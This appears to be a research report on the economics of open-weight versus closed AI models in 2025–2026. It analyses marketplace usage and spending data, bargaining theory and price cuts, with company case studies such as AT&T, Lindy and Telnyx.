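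The effect of open models should be measured against a market where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete, rather than against a closed developer without rivals. If a closed competitor matches a new model after two months and an open one after three, the closed competitor has already removed most of the new model's advantage. The open model has more effect on later prices, because two or three closed vendors might keep prices high between them, while many independent hosts of an open model could not. Open models may therefore reduce income from older and smaller closed models more than from the newest.

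Competition from open models could affect how many firms can afford to stay at the frontier. Suppose closed models together earn $60 billion a year above running costs, and each frontier firm must spend $10 billion a year on research to keep up. The market can support six such firms. If open models reduce the total to $25 billion, it can support two. Buyers pay less, but fewer companies develop the most capable models. Someone worried about a few firms controlling those models might not welcome this outcome, despite the lower prices.

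The effect gets stronger as the products become more alike. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat cite a model by Bitzer (2000) in which competition between very similar free and paid programs pushes the price below the paid developer's average cost, so that developer stops working on its program. If leading AI firms stopped developing models for this reason, open developers would also lose, to the extent that they learn from those firms' results or train on their models' outputs. Progress would then depend more on companies like Nvidia, which benefit from better models without having to sell them.

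Free rivals can also change what closed developers spend on. The most a developer can charge rises by the same amount whether it makes its model worth $1 more to customers or makes leaving cost them $1 more. But an open model can catch up in quality more easily than it can undo customers' dependence on the developer's software. As open models get closer, closed developers should therefore find it more attractive to invest in agents, stored records and connections to office systems that customers would have to rebuild elsewhere. Some of these are useful to customers anyway, so it's hard to tell from outside how much of the spending is meant to keep customers from leaving.

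None of the three formal models settles how open models affect closed developers' investment. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, Economides and Katsamakas leave innovation to future research, and in the third model the quality of Windows depends on how many people use it, not on how much Microsoft spends on research. So far, closed developers' spending has risen very fast even though open models trail by only a few months, so free rivals evidently haven't made the investment look hopeless. But investors may be counting on market power that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can observe how much closed developers would have spent without open models.

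### Predictions that data can test

If open models limit what closed vendors can charge, those vendors should cut prices soon after a comparable open model appears, and should cut them most for jobs the open model does equally well. They should barely change their prices for the hardest work.

Once an open model matches a closed one in quality, any remaining price difference should reflect switching costs or factors that benchmarks don't measure, such as trust. Nagle and Yue found that closed models kept about 80% of use on one platform despite an average price six times that of open models, which suggests that these factors are large. If switching costs are the main factor, new customers should choose open models noticeably more often than established customers with the same needs. If both groups choose alike, trust or unmeasured quality is probably more important.

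Economic theory predicts that open models will have a smaller share of spending than of use. Application makers that buy from a separate closed vendor should switch to open models first, because they pay two margins.

Xu and colleagues' theory depends on how much of a customer's experience with one model carries over to another, and they propose an experiment to measure this. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then have them adapt either that model or a rival to a new task of the same difficulty. If practice helps about equally with both models, customers aren't tied to the model they know, and the openness trap is unlikely. If it helps only with the familiar model, developers have good reason to charge little at first and to be careful about what they publish.

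The main sign of whether free models discourage investment is how many companies still train closed models at the frontier as the lag of open models shrinks. If free models do discourage investment, closed developers should drop out or slow their research spending, and those that remain should put more of their money into products that are hard for customers to leave. If the number of closed frontier developers holds steady and their research budgets keep growing as the lag shrinks, the concern will look exaggerated.

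## How much use and spending has moved to open models?

In 2025, open models had a small share of both use and spending. During 2026, their share of tokens rose very quickly on OpenRouter and Vercel, the two marketplaces with the best public data, but most of the money still went to closed vendors.

### The closed lead in 2025

Nobody has a complete count of AI use. Each closed vendor knows only its own sales, and outsiders can't see what a company runs on its own machines. Researchers therefore rely heavily on data from OpenRouter, where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credits its customers buy and otherwise passes on each host's price.

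Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, closed models from the leading developers earned $4.2 million and open ones earned $142,000. Anthropic alone earned $2.7 million, while DeepSeek, which earned the most among open developers, made $76,000.

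Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones on average. (The paper also gives average prices per million tokens of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, which is closer to an eighth, presumably because the averages were calculated differently.) Yet open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, they took an average of 27 weeks to match a new GPQA record set by a closed model. A year later, they took 13 weeks.

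Nagle and Yue also found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones, after adjusting for price and test scores. The difference is no longer statistically significant when they allow the effect of test scores to differ between the two groups. They also can't separate the effect of openness from other influences on use, such as a developer's reputation.

### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

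Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" if an open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less in the same week. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but customers used it far more.

If OpenRouter users had switched to an open model whenever one was both better and cheaper than the model they were using, their spending would have fallen by an estimated 57% to 80%, based on weekly calculations for June to August 2025. The estimate depends on the benchmark and on whether users picked the strongest, cheapest or best-value alternative. The median was 70.6%.

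To apply this to the whole market, they needed to know its size. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had estimated it for the first half of 2025 from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Nagle and Yue projected this to $35.1 billion for the full year, which gives

*70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion in unrealised savings.*

The result ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion with other savings rates and estimates of the market. Every version assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of it.

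The larger problem is that Nagle and Yue judged whether a model was "dominated" only by its price per token and benchmark scores, as they acknowledge. A model that does worse on both may still be faster, safer, more reliable or better suited to a customer's work. Their savings estimate also excludes the cost of switching.

Price per token can mislead too, because some models need more tokens for the same job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese models, compares Kimi K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's tokens cost roughly half as much, but K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the median model on Artificial Analysis's tests, and running all the tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

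The estimate depends most on Anthropic's customers. They accounted for about 62% of the revenue in that September week, so even if every other model had been free, spending would have fallen by only 38%. A saving of 70% is possible only if most of Anthropic's customers could have switched without losing anything they cared about. Many of them were programmers, and the study's coding benchmark consists of competition puzzles, which are quite unlike a long job in a large existing program. Much of the $24.8 billion may therefore be what buyers were willing to pay for qualities the benchmarks missed, so it seems wrong to treat it as wasted.

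Nagle and Yue also estimated that total spending would have been 1.0% to 3.5% higher, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market, if users of open models had instead bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. These savings are small partly because few people used open models, and partly because closed developers also sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Some customers of expensive closed models could therefore have saved money by switching to cheaper closed ones.

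### Different buyers for different tasks

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter and records of companies that buy models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It finds that open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same measured ability.

In the paper's weekly data, the open share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming. The August peak contradicts the paper's introduction, which puts the open share "consistently below 30%". It is also well above the 15–30% range that Nagle and Yue found on the same platform that summer. The two teams may have classified models or counted free use differently. A single popular release could shift the open share by many percentage points.

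Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly use responds to price by comparing hosts that sold the same open model on the same day. The price elasticity was −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. Some of this response came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. Total demand for AI should respond less, since a host that cuts its price takes some of its new business from other hosts. Cheaper open models are therefore unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. The estimate covers only open models, so it doesn't measure how many customers would leave a closed model for an open one.

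Programmers used more capable models on average than other customers did, while people who needed translations mostly chose much weaker and cheaper ones. Even at the 90th percentile of model capability, tokens came from models well below the best available. This leaves plenty of work for open models that are less capable than the frontier ones.

Use was concentrated within each kind of work, despite the wide choice of models. In 2025 the average HHI by developer was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for all tasks combined, because different developers led in different tasks.

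Just over half of companies on Azure used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, down from three-quarters two years earlier. But most companies that used several models still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one, so Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mostly experimenting. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its customers had fewer serious alternatives than OpenRouter's.

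### The reversal on OpenRouter

In 2026 the pattern on OpenRouter changed greatly. Taboga compared use in three weeks, and for the leading American labs counted only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Four labs' closed models (trillion) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
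| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs lost most of their share while their volume grew nearly fortyfold. Between January and July 2026, OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew by about 50 trillion tokens, and the four labs' closed models got only 17% of the increase. Open models seem to have taken on a great deal of new work, though one can't tell from totals like these how much of it would otherwise have gone to closed models. Closed models from smaller developers also account for some of the other 77% of July's tokens.

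By late November OpenRouter was handling 210 trillion tokens a week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, up from one a year earlier, according to 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026) in the Chinese edition. These figures count Chinese models rather than open ones, but DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had the top three models, are both known for releasing weights.

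DeepSeek's two most popular models processed 38% of all tokens that week, which by itself adds almost 1,500 points to an HHI by developer. Open models have made OpenRouter much less dependent on the American labs while considerably increasing its dependence on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's position is also volatile. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed DeepSeek's leading model down 28% in early December, though still far ahead of every other model.

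### Tokens and dollars on Vercel

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly figures for both tokens and spending. The April and June figures below come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols reported the August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

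| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October the open share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

The two columns together show that in August, the average token from an open model cost about an eighth as much as the average token from other models. Open models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, while all other models had 44% and 86%. Dividing spending share by token share gives 0.25 for open models and 1.95 for the others.

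Closed vendors were losing share in a fast-growing market. Total spending on the gateway rose 37% in July, so spending on models outside the open group still rose by about 30%. Anthropic received 65% of spending that month but handled 30% of the tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other leading closed lab together received 89% of spending, down from at least 93% in each of the previous seven months.

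These July shares give an HHI by developer of between about 1,800 and 2,000 for tokens, which is around the threshold for a highly concentrated market. For spending, Anthropic's share alone contributes more than 4,200 points. Open models had made use fairly dispersed, but most of the money still went to Anthropic, a closed vendor.

Cheap models contributed almost nothing to the rise in spending on open models. DeepSeek went from under 1% of tokens in April to a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely moved that month. Nearly all the increase came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Both are built for long agentic tasks, which closed models had dominated. Their success suggests that open developers can earn substantial revenue, but by charging prices much closer to those of closed vendors.

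The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6% in July, almost entirely because customers changed their mix of models. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models. They switched models much more than the Azure companies that Demirer and colleagues had studied a year earlier.

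Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so it overstates spending on any vendor that gives discounts. It also counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open, which leaves out models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The open share was probably somewhat higher than Vercel's figure.

### What the marketplaces miss

OpenRouter is a marketplace that makes it easy to switch models, so the people who choose it are probably more willing than most to try open ones. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and programming made up nearly half of their use in late 2025. OpenRouter was also small, handling just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in the second quarter alone.

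Marketplace figures leave out most direct sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, purchases through the large clouds, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Including these would presumably raise the closed models' share. The figures also leave out open models that companies run on their own machines, which would lower that share. Nobody knows how large this private use is, but it would have to be enormous to offset the other omissions.

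Heavy users can also distort the token shares, because a few customers running agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of ordinary offices. In June, when open models had 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any open model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

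Surveys of large companies correct for some of this. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of companies' spending on models and that 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production. In a separate panel of roughly 1,000 companies, around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic.

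Menlo Ventures got a different ranking, with Anthropic at 40% of enterprise spending, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, according to kcalhoon's summary. That leaves 12% for every other developer, open or closed. The two surveys' rankings differ so much that neither can be very precise, and both firms invest in AI companies, including OpenRouter. But both found that a few closed vendors took most of the money. The surveys seem to predate the surge in open models in the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether large companies have since moved to open models as marketplace users did.

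Developers' own sales give a rough check. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga. Yicai, which published 刘's article, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate more than 200 times Moonshot's. The gap has probably narrowed since June, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The gap also exaggerates the difference in what customers spend on the two firms' models, because other hosts can sell Moonshot's models and keep much of the revenue.

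A better estimate would add up what all the hosts earn from open models. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) uses three specialised hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, as indicators. Amazon and Microsoft probably sell a lot of access to open models too, but they don't appear to publish separate figures. Lambert calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

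### Why customers stay with closed models

Most customers want a working service, and the model is only one part of it. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code also includes software that selects the model's input, runs the model repeatedly, carries out its commands and handles errors. Taboga argues that this software, often called a harness, accounts for much of the quality that users notice. A company that downloads weights has to build a harness or get one elsewhere.

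The model also needs tools, such as a web browser or access to a customer database, and a way to find current information. Its training data stops at a certain date, so to answer a question about yesterday's share prices or a newly amended regulation, it needs a search system that has already collected and indexed the relevant pages. Google has one of the best, and publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone else a comparable system.

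Serving capacity is another constraint. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet demand. K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But GLM 5.2, another open model, produced 177 tokens a second, faster than any closed model in Taboga's comparison. When a developer runs out of capacity, other hosts can also serve its open model if the licence permits it.

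Banks, hospitals and government offices often need guarantees about how a supplier handles their data, how reliable the service will be and who is liable when something goes wrong. Downloaded model weights come with none of these guarantees, but a cloud company can offer them for open models, as Azure could for the Meta and DeepSeek models it hosts. The need for guarantees is therefore a stronger argument against running a model oneself than against using open models in general.

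Besides rewriting instructions and repeating tests, a company that switches models may have to connect the new one to its other software and set up new access permissions. Individual users may lose their saved conversations. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle says people build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so leaving may save money eventually but is expensive at first. Large savings can still make switching worthwhile. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

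Some customers stay with closed models because they are mistaken about open ones or haven't looked at them. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their private data to competitors, but organisations can avoid this by running the model themselves. Others may not know how good the newer open models are, or may prefer a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for choosing it.

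The evidence from Vercel suggests that the difficulty of switching models isn't the main reason for Anthropic's large share of spending on Vercel's gateway. Customers can change models there by editing one line of code. They may still have to adapt their instructions and repeat their tests, so Vercel goes too far in concluding that nothing locks them in. But when Claude Fable 5 returned in July after a three-week suspension under export controls, nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Some of these teams may already have been using other Claude models, but they weren't tied to this one.

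In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the gateway's tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Customers seem to be giving routine work to a cheap model and paying a great deal for help with the hardest parts. Switching costs and bundling may matter much more for office software and consumer subscriptions, where people don't choose a model for each task. The marketplaces have no data on those products.

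## Do open models help buyers who stay with closed vendors?

On the marketplaces with public data, most of the money still goes to closed vendors. But their customers may pay less because they could switch to an open model. How much less depends on whether the vendor believes they would switch.

### Bargaining with an alternative

Suppose a closed service is worth 100 a year to a company and costs the vendor 20 to supply, so a deal creates a gain of 80. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain equally, the price is 60 and each side is 40 better off.

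An open model then appears that is worth 80 to the company. It costs 10 to run and 15 to switch to, so the company would gain 80 − 10 − 15 = 55 by leaving. The company and the closed vendor can still both do better by making a deal, because the closed service creates a gain of 80 and the open model creates only 55.

In the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of the remaining gain. The company gets 55 plus half of the remaining 25, or 67.5, so the price is 100 − 67.5 = 32.5. The company pays 27.5 a year less because the open model is available, even though it doesn't use that model.

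Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that this calculation can exaggerate the buyer's power. They analysed talks in which the two sides take turns making offers and agree because delay hurts them both. In such talks, the option of leaving for good matters only if it beats the deal the buyer would get anyway. Leaving is worth 55 to the company and the ordinary deal is worth 40, so the vendor has to match the 55 but doesn't have to exceed it. The price is therefore 45, the same as the price ceiling from the theory of free and paid models: an open price of 10, plus 20 of extra value, plus 15 for switching.

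If switching costs rise to 45, leaving is worth only 25. The vendor won't believe that the company would give up a gain of 40 to get 25, so the price returns to 60.

| Switching cost | Buyer's gain from leaving | Price under Nash bargaining | Price under Binmore and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | none | 60 | 60 |
| 45 | 25 | 47.5 | 60 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 | 55 | 32.5 | 45 |
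| 0 | 70 | 25 | 30 |

Which prediction fits AI better depends on what the buyer can do during a dispute. A company that sends all its work to one closed vendor has no substitute to use while it negotiates, so the prices in the last column are more realistic. A company that already runs an open model alongside the closed one can move work to it the same afternoon and move it back after an agreement. It gets much of the alternative's benefit during the talks, which brings the price closer to Nash's. Using an open model for a fifth of the work may therefore save more than the cost of that fifth.

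The vendor can have an alternative too. If it is short of chips and could gain 25 by selling the same capacity to someone else, the two sides' alternatives add up to 55 + 25 = 80, the whole gain from a deal. The Nash price then rises from 32.5 to 45, because a vendor with scarce computing power loses less when a customer leaves.

Many customers pay the list price without bargaining. Suppose competition among closed vendors holds one vendor's list price at 60, each customer costs the vendor 20 to serve, and 40 of its 100 customers will now leave unless they pay 45. If the vendor keeps the price at 60, it earns 40 from each of the 60 customers who stay, or 2,400 in total. If it cuts the price to 45 for everyone, it earns 25 from each of 100 customers, or 2,500, so it makes the cut and the 60 customers who couldn't leave benefit too. If only 30 customers could leave, the vendor would earn more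 by keeping the price at 60 and losing them.

The vendor earns even more with private discounts. If it charges 45 to the 40 customers who might leave and 60 to the rest, it earns 3,400, and the customers who can't leave gain nothing from the open model.

### What companies did when their bills rose

AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day. It built software, called a router, that chooses the most cost-effective model for each request and can change models partway through a conversation. In *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer wrote that only a small percentage of the company's tasks need the most sophisticated models.

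Published figures for AT&T's use of open models vary. On 12 August, Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put them at about 25% of the company's AI use. On 20 August, The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* put them at 40% of employees' queries. The New York Times' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reported a rise from 20% of AI use in May to 40% by early September. The widely repeated figures, 40% of AI workloads now and 70% within a year, come from a Financial Times report summarised in fnnews' *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (2026).

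AT&T's 70% goal looks more like an expectation than a fixed plan, and its date is uncertain. The company had told Dow Jones that it expected 70% to 80% "over time", and The Information reported a goal of 60% to 70% in the coming years.

AT&T is keeping its closed vendors but aims to hold employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat by sending more of the work elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), which relays The Information's article. The savings AT&T has described come from using cheaper models, and it hasn't announced better terms from either vendor. The Information reported that the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks fell by up to 56% when AT&T began using an outside company's router, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, writes that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%, which is a broader claim than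 The Information made.

Tinder, the dating app, had a smaller AI bill, but it was growing faster, from an annual rate of about $1 million in January to $10 million in July. The company began moving some requests from non-technical users to open models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold increase, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). He thought OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, and he saw little reason to pay for closed models once open ones caught up with those two.

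In the bargaining example, that would make the open model worth 100, the same as the closed one. Leaving would then be worth 75, and the vendor could charge at most 25, only 5 above its cost. Tinder hasn't reached that point in all of its work, but the prospect of reaching it should already make Tinder reluctant to sign a long contract at today's prices.

Lindy, the start-up that moved from Claude to DeepSeek, is the clearest case of a customer carrying out the threat to switch. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had been its largest expense, above the payroll for more than two dozen employees. Despite reports that Lindy moved all its traffic, it still runs Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a task needs a more capable model, according to *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*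 by Škvorc, a Lindy engineer. The cost of running models for the traffic that moved fell by about 90%.

The move took a lot of testing. Lindy replayed real tasks on several models and found that a model's score could depend on the host. Kimi K2.5 did well in these tests but then failed with real users, one of whom compared the change in the assistant to brain surgery. With DeepSeek, Lindy moved a few users first and watched for whether people kept using the product, which takes at least a few weeks to find out.

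Crivello told CNBC that he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Winning Lindy back may take a bigger cut than keeping it would have. In the example, the closed vendor can keep the buyer by charging 45. Once the buyer has left and paid the switching cost of 15, it gains 70 a year from the open model, so the vendor has to charge 30 or less to win it back. If returning costs the buyer another 15, the vendor has to charge 15 or less, which is below its own cost. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to offer discounts before customers leave.

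Marty Kausas, the chief executive of the customer support platform Pylon, estimated that one vendor had given his company $1.6 million in free tokens in 2026. Another gave $65,000 and a third $10,000, according to The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Kausas said he saw "zero loyalty" among customers. The vendors' names aren't public, and they may have worried more about losing Pylon to one another than to an open model. The free tokens are also private discounts, so they don't help customers who can't credibly threaten to leave.

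Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, avoided most of a price increase by using open models, while still buying from closed vendors. It had run 1,000 agents on a leading Anthropic model through subscriptions costing $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped allowing subscriptions to be used with outside software. Its chief executive estimated that usage-based pricing would have cost about $100,000 a day. Telnyx now runs its 1,400 agents on Z.ai's open models, and pays for Anthropic's Fable to plan the work and OpenAI's Sol to review it. Without a usable open model, it would have had to pay far more, find another closed vendor or run fewer agents.

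### What caused the price cuts?

OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on 30 July, three weeks after launching them. It cut Luna, the cheapest, by 80% and Terra, the middle one, by 20%. It kept the price of Sol, the flagship, unchanged until 21 August, then cut it for three months, according to AskFuzz. The other prices in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

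| Model | Type | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | Closed | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | Closed | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, until 21 August | Closed | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | Closed | 4.00 | 20.00 |

The July price cuts fit the theory that open models hold down prices mainly for easier work. OpenAI cut prices most on its model for the most routine jobs and not at all on its model for the hardest ones. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, had told NPR in mid-July that he expected American developers to respond competitively to the Chinese models, perhaps by keeping prices in check.

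The timing is less conclusive. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks before the cuts, but K3 costs far more than Luna ever did. Luna's nearest competitor among the open models in the table is DeepSeek V4, and Lindy had been moving work to a version of V4 since May. By 11 June, five weeks before the K3 announcement, OpenAI was also considering "drastic price cuts" to win customers from Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Backlist's *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts in an Anthropic price war* (2026).

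Luna's new price is also lower than competition from V4 Pro alone would require. Luna is cheaper than V4 Pro for any job with more than about 1.4 input tokens per output token, which probably includes most business tasks. If customers thought the two models were equally good and found it costly to switch, OpenAI could have charged more than DeepSeek does and still kept its existing customers. It may have set a lower price to win new customers or take business from Anthropic. Luna may also be less capable than V4 Pro, in which case it competes mainly with V4 Flash, the smaller version that Lindy uses.

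OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency, reporting that better low-level code had reduced the cost of serving the model by 20% and that other experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If those gains combine, they lower costs by about 30%. That could easily cover Terra's 20% cut, but an 80% cut would require much larger savings elsewhere or a lower profit margin. Efficiency can also make a cut possible without being the reason for it, since a company with no competitors could keep most of the savings. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported the efficiency gains and also mentioned pressure from cheap Chinese open models.

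The August price cut to Sol looks more like a response to Anthropic, which had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model. But Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described both companies as trying to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models. The two causes can reinforce each other. Once OpenAI lowers a price because of DeepSeek, Anthropic has to respond to OpenAI, even to compete for customers who would never consider a Chinese model.

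Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, uses Ramp's payment data to report that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Between 1 August and early September, the average fell 38% for OpenAI's customers, to $0.48, and 22% for Anthropic's, to $0.90.

Part of this drop came from customers choosing cheaper models. The frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Even if the other models had been free, that shift alone would have lowered the average price by only 15%. The rest must have come from lower prices or from customers switching models within each group, such as from Fable 5 to Opus 5. The comparison is rough because the 15% applies to all vendors together.

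Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. This could mean that open models had little to do with the fall in prices, or that they affected prices without being used much. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) takes the second view, arguing that open models don't need market share to set the price.

The 3.6% is also a share of companies rather than of spending. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp's platform account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue there, so a few large customers can matter more than thousands of small ones. In an IDC survey cited by The Next Web, 47% of 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees said they used a Chinese-made model for at least one purpose. Large companies seem much more likely than small ones to have an alternative ready, although using a model for one purpose doesn't mean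 a company could move most of its work to it.

In September, The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that business customers speaking at its AI Agenda Live conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping costs down. The evidence that open models helped lower prices is strongest for routine work. For flagship models, competition between OpenAI and Anthropic alone could explain most of the price cuts.

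### Which buyers can credibly threaten to leave?

Volume matters because much of the cost of testing and switching is fixed. At Ramp's average price of $0.68 per million tokens, AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day would cost about $11 million a year. If open models saved 80% of that, a $300,000 project to test and install them would pay for itself in about two weeks. A company with 1% of AT&T's traffic would save around $90,000 a year, so the same project would take more than three years to pay for itself, and by then the model would be long out of date. The $300,000 is an assumption, and AT&T may pay quite different prices, but small companies clearly have less to gain from threatening to switch, since preparing to do so costs them as much.

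Routine work is easier to move to a cheaper model because that model can do it well enough and the company can check the results. At Uber, the most expensive open model costs $0.30 per code review, while frontier models cost from $0.50 to $2.50, according to Gergely. Uber tests models on its own work every week, so it knows which jobs it could move. It has cut the cost of an average AI session by 52%, partly through caching and less intensive use of advanced models.

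A company with skilled engineers can also improve the open models it could use instead. Pinterest trains open models further on its own data and says they do better on its tasks than closed models, at less than 8% of the cost. The legal AI company Harvey trained Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and lets it call on Anthropic's Fable 5 when a task looks hard, so Harvey still needs Anthropic, but for a smaller part of the work.

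The buyer also has to be willing to use the available open models. AT&T studies Chinese models but doesn't use them, and relies on American ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. If the best open model a company will accept is worth 65 instead of 80, the company gains only 65 − 10 − 15 = 40 by leaving its closed vendor. The ordinary deal already gives it that much, so under Binmore and co-authors' theory the price stays at 60. A ban on Chinese models would therefore weaken the bargaining position of companies that would be willing to use them, even if they never have.

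Buyers with the hardest tasks gain little bargaining power by threatening to switch to open models. Comment.io, a start-up making software for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model wouldn't be worth it if the company then had to spend two or three weeks fixing the model's mistakes. Its chief executive added that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount, and that he would consider Chinese and other open models when the discounts ended. Open models may protect such a company from a steep price increase later, even though they don't lower its bill now.

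High switching costs also weaken the threat to leave, even for companies that could use a less capable model. In Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026), one supplier described customers as "really scared" of relying on a single AI company that might later overcharge them. Buyers are better off preparing an alternative before they sign, while they still have little to migrate.

Companies that need a supplier they can hold liable depend on which open models the large clouds offer. The Next Web reported that, in late July, the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google didn't yet support the leading Chinese open models. A company that could buy only through those services had fewer alternatives than one would expect from the download figures.

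Strict rules can also favour open models. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that finance and healthcare companies are among the most interested in open models, because they want to keep data on their own machines. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, uses open models for an internal chat system and doesn't send customer data to outside frontier models. A bank with the staff to run an open model safely may have a very credible threat to leave its closed vendor, while a small clinic under similar rules has almost none.

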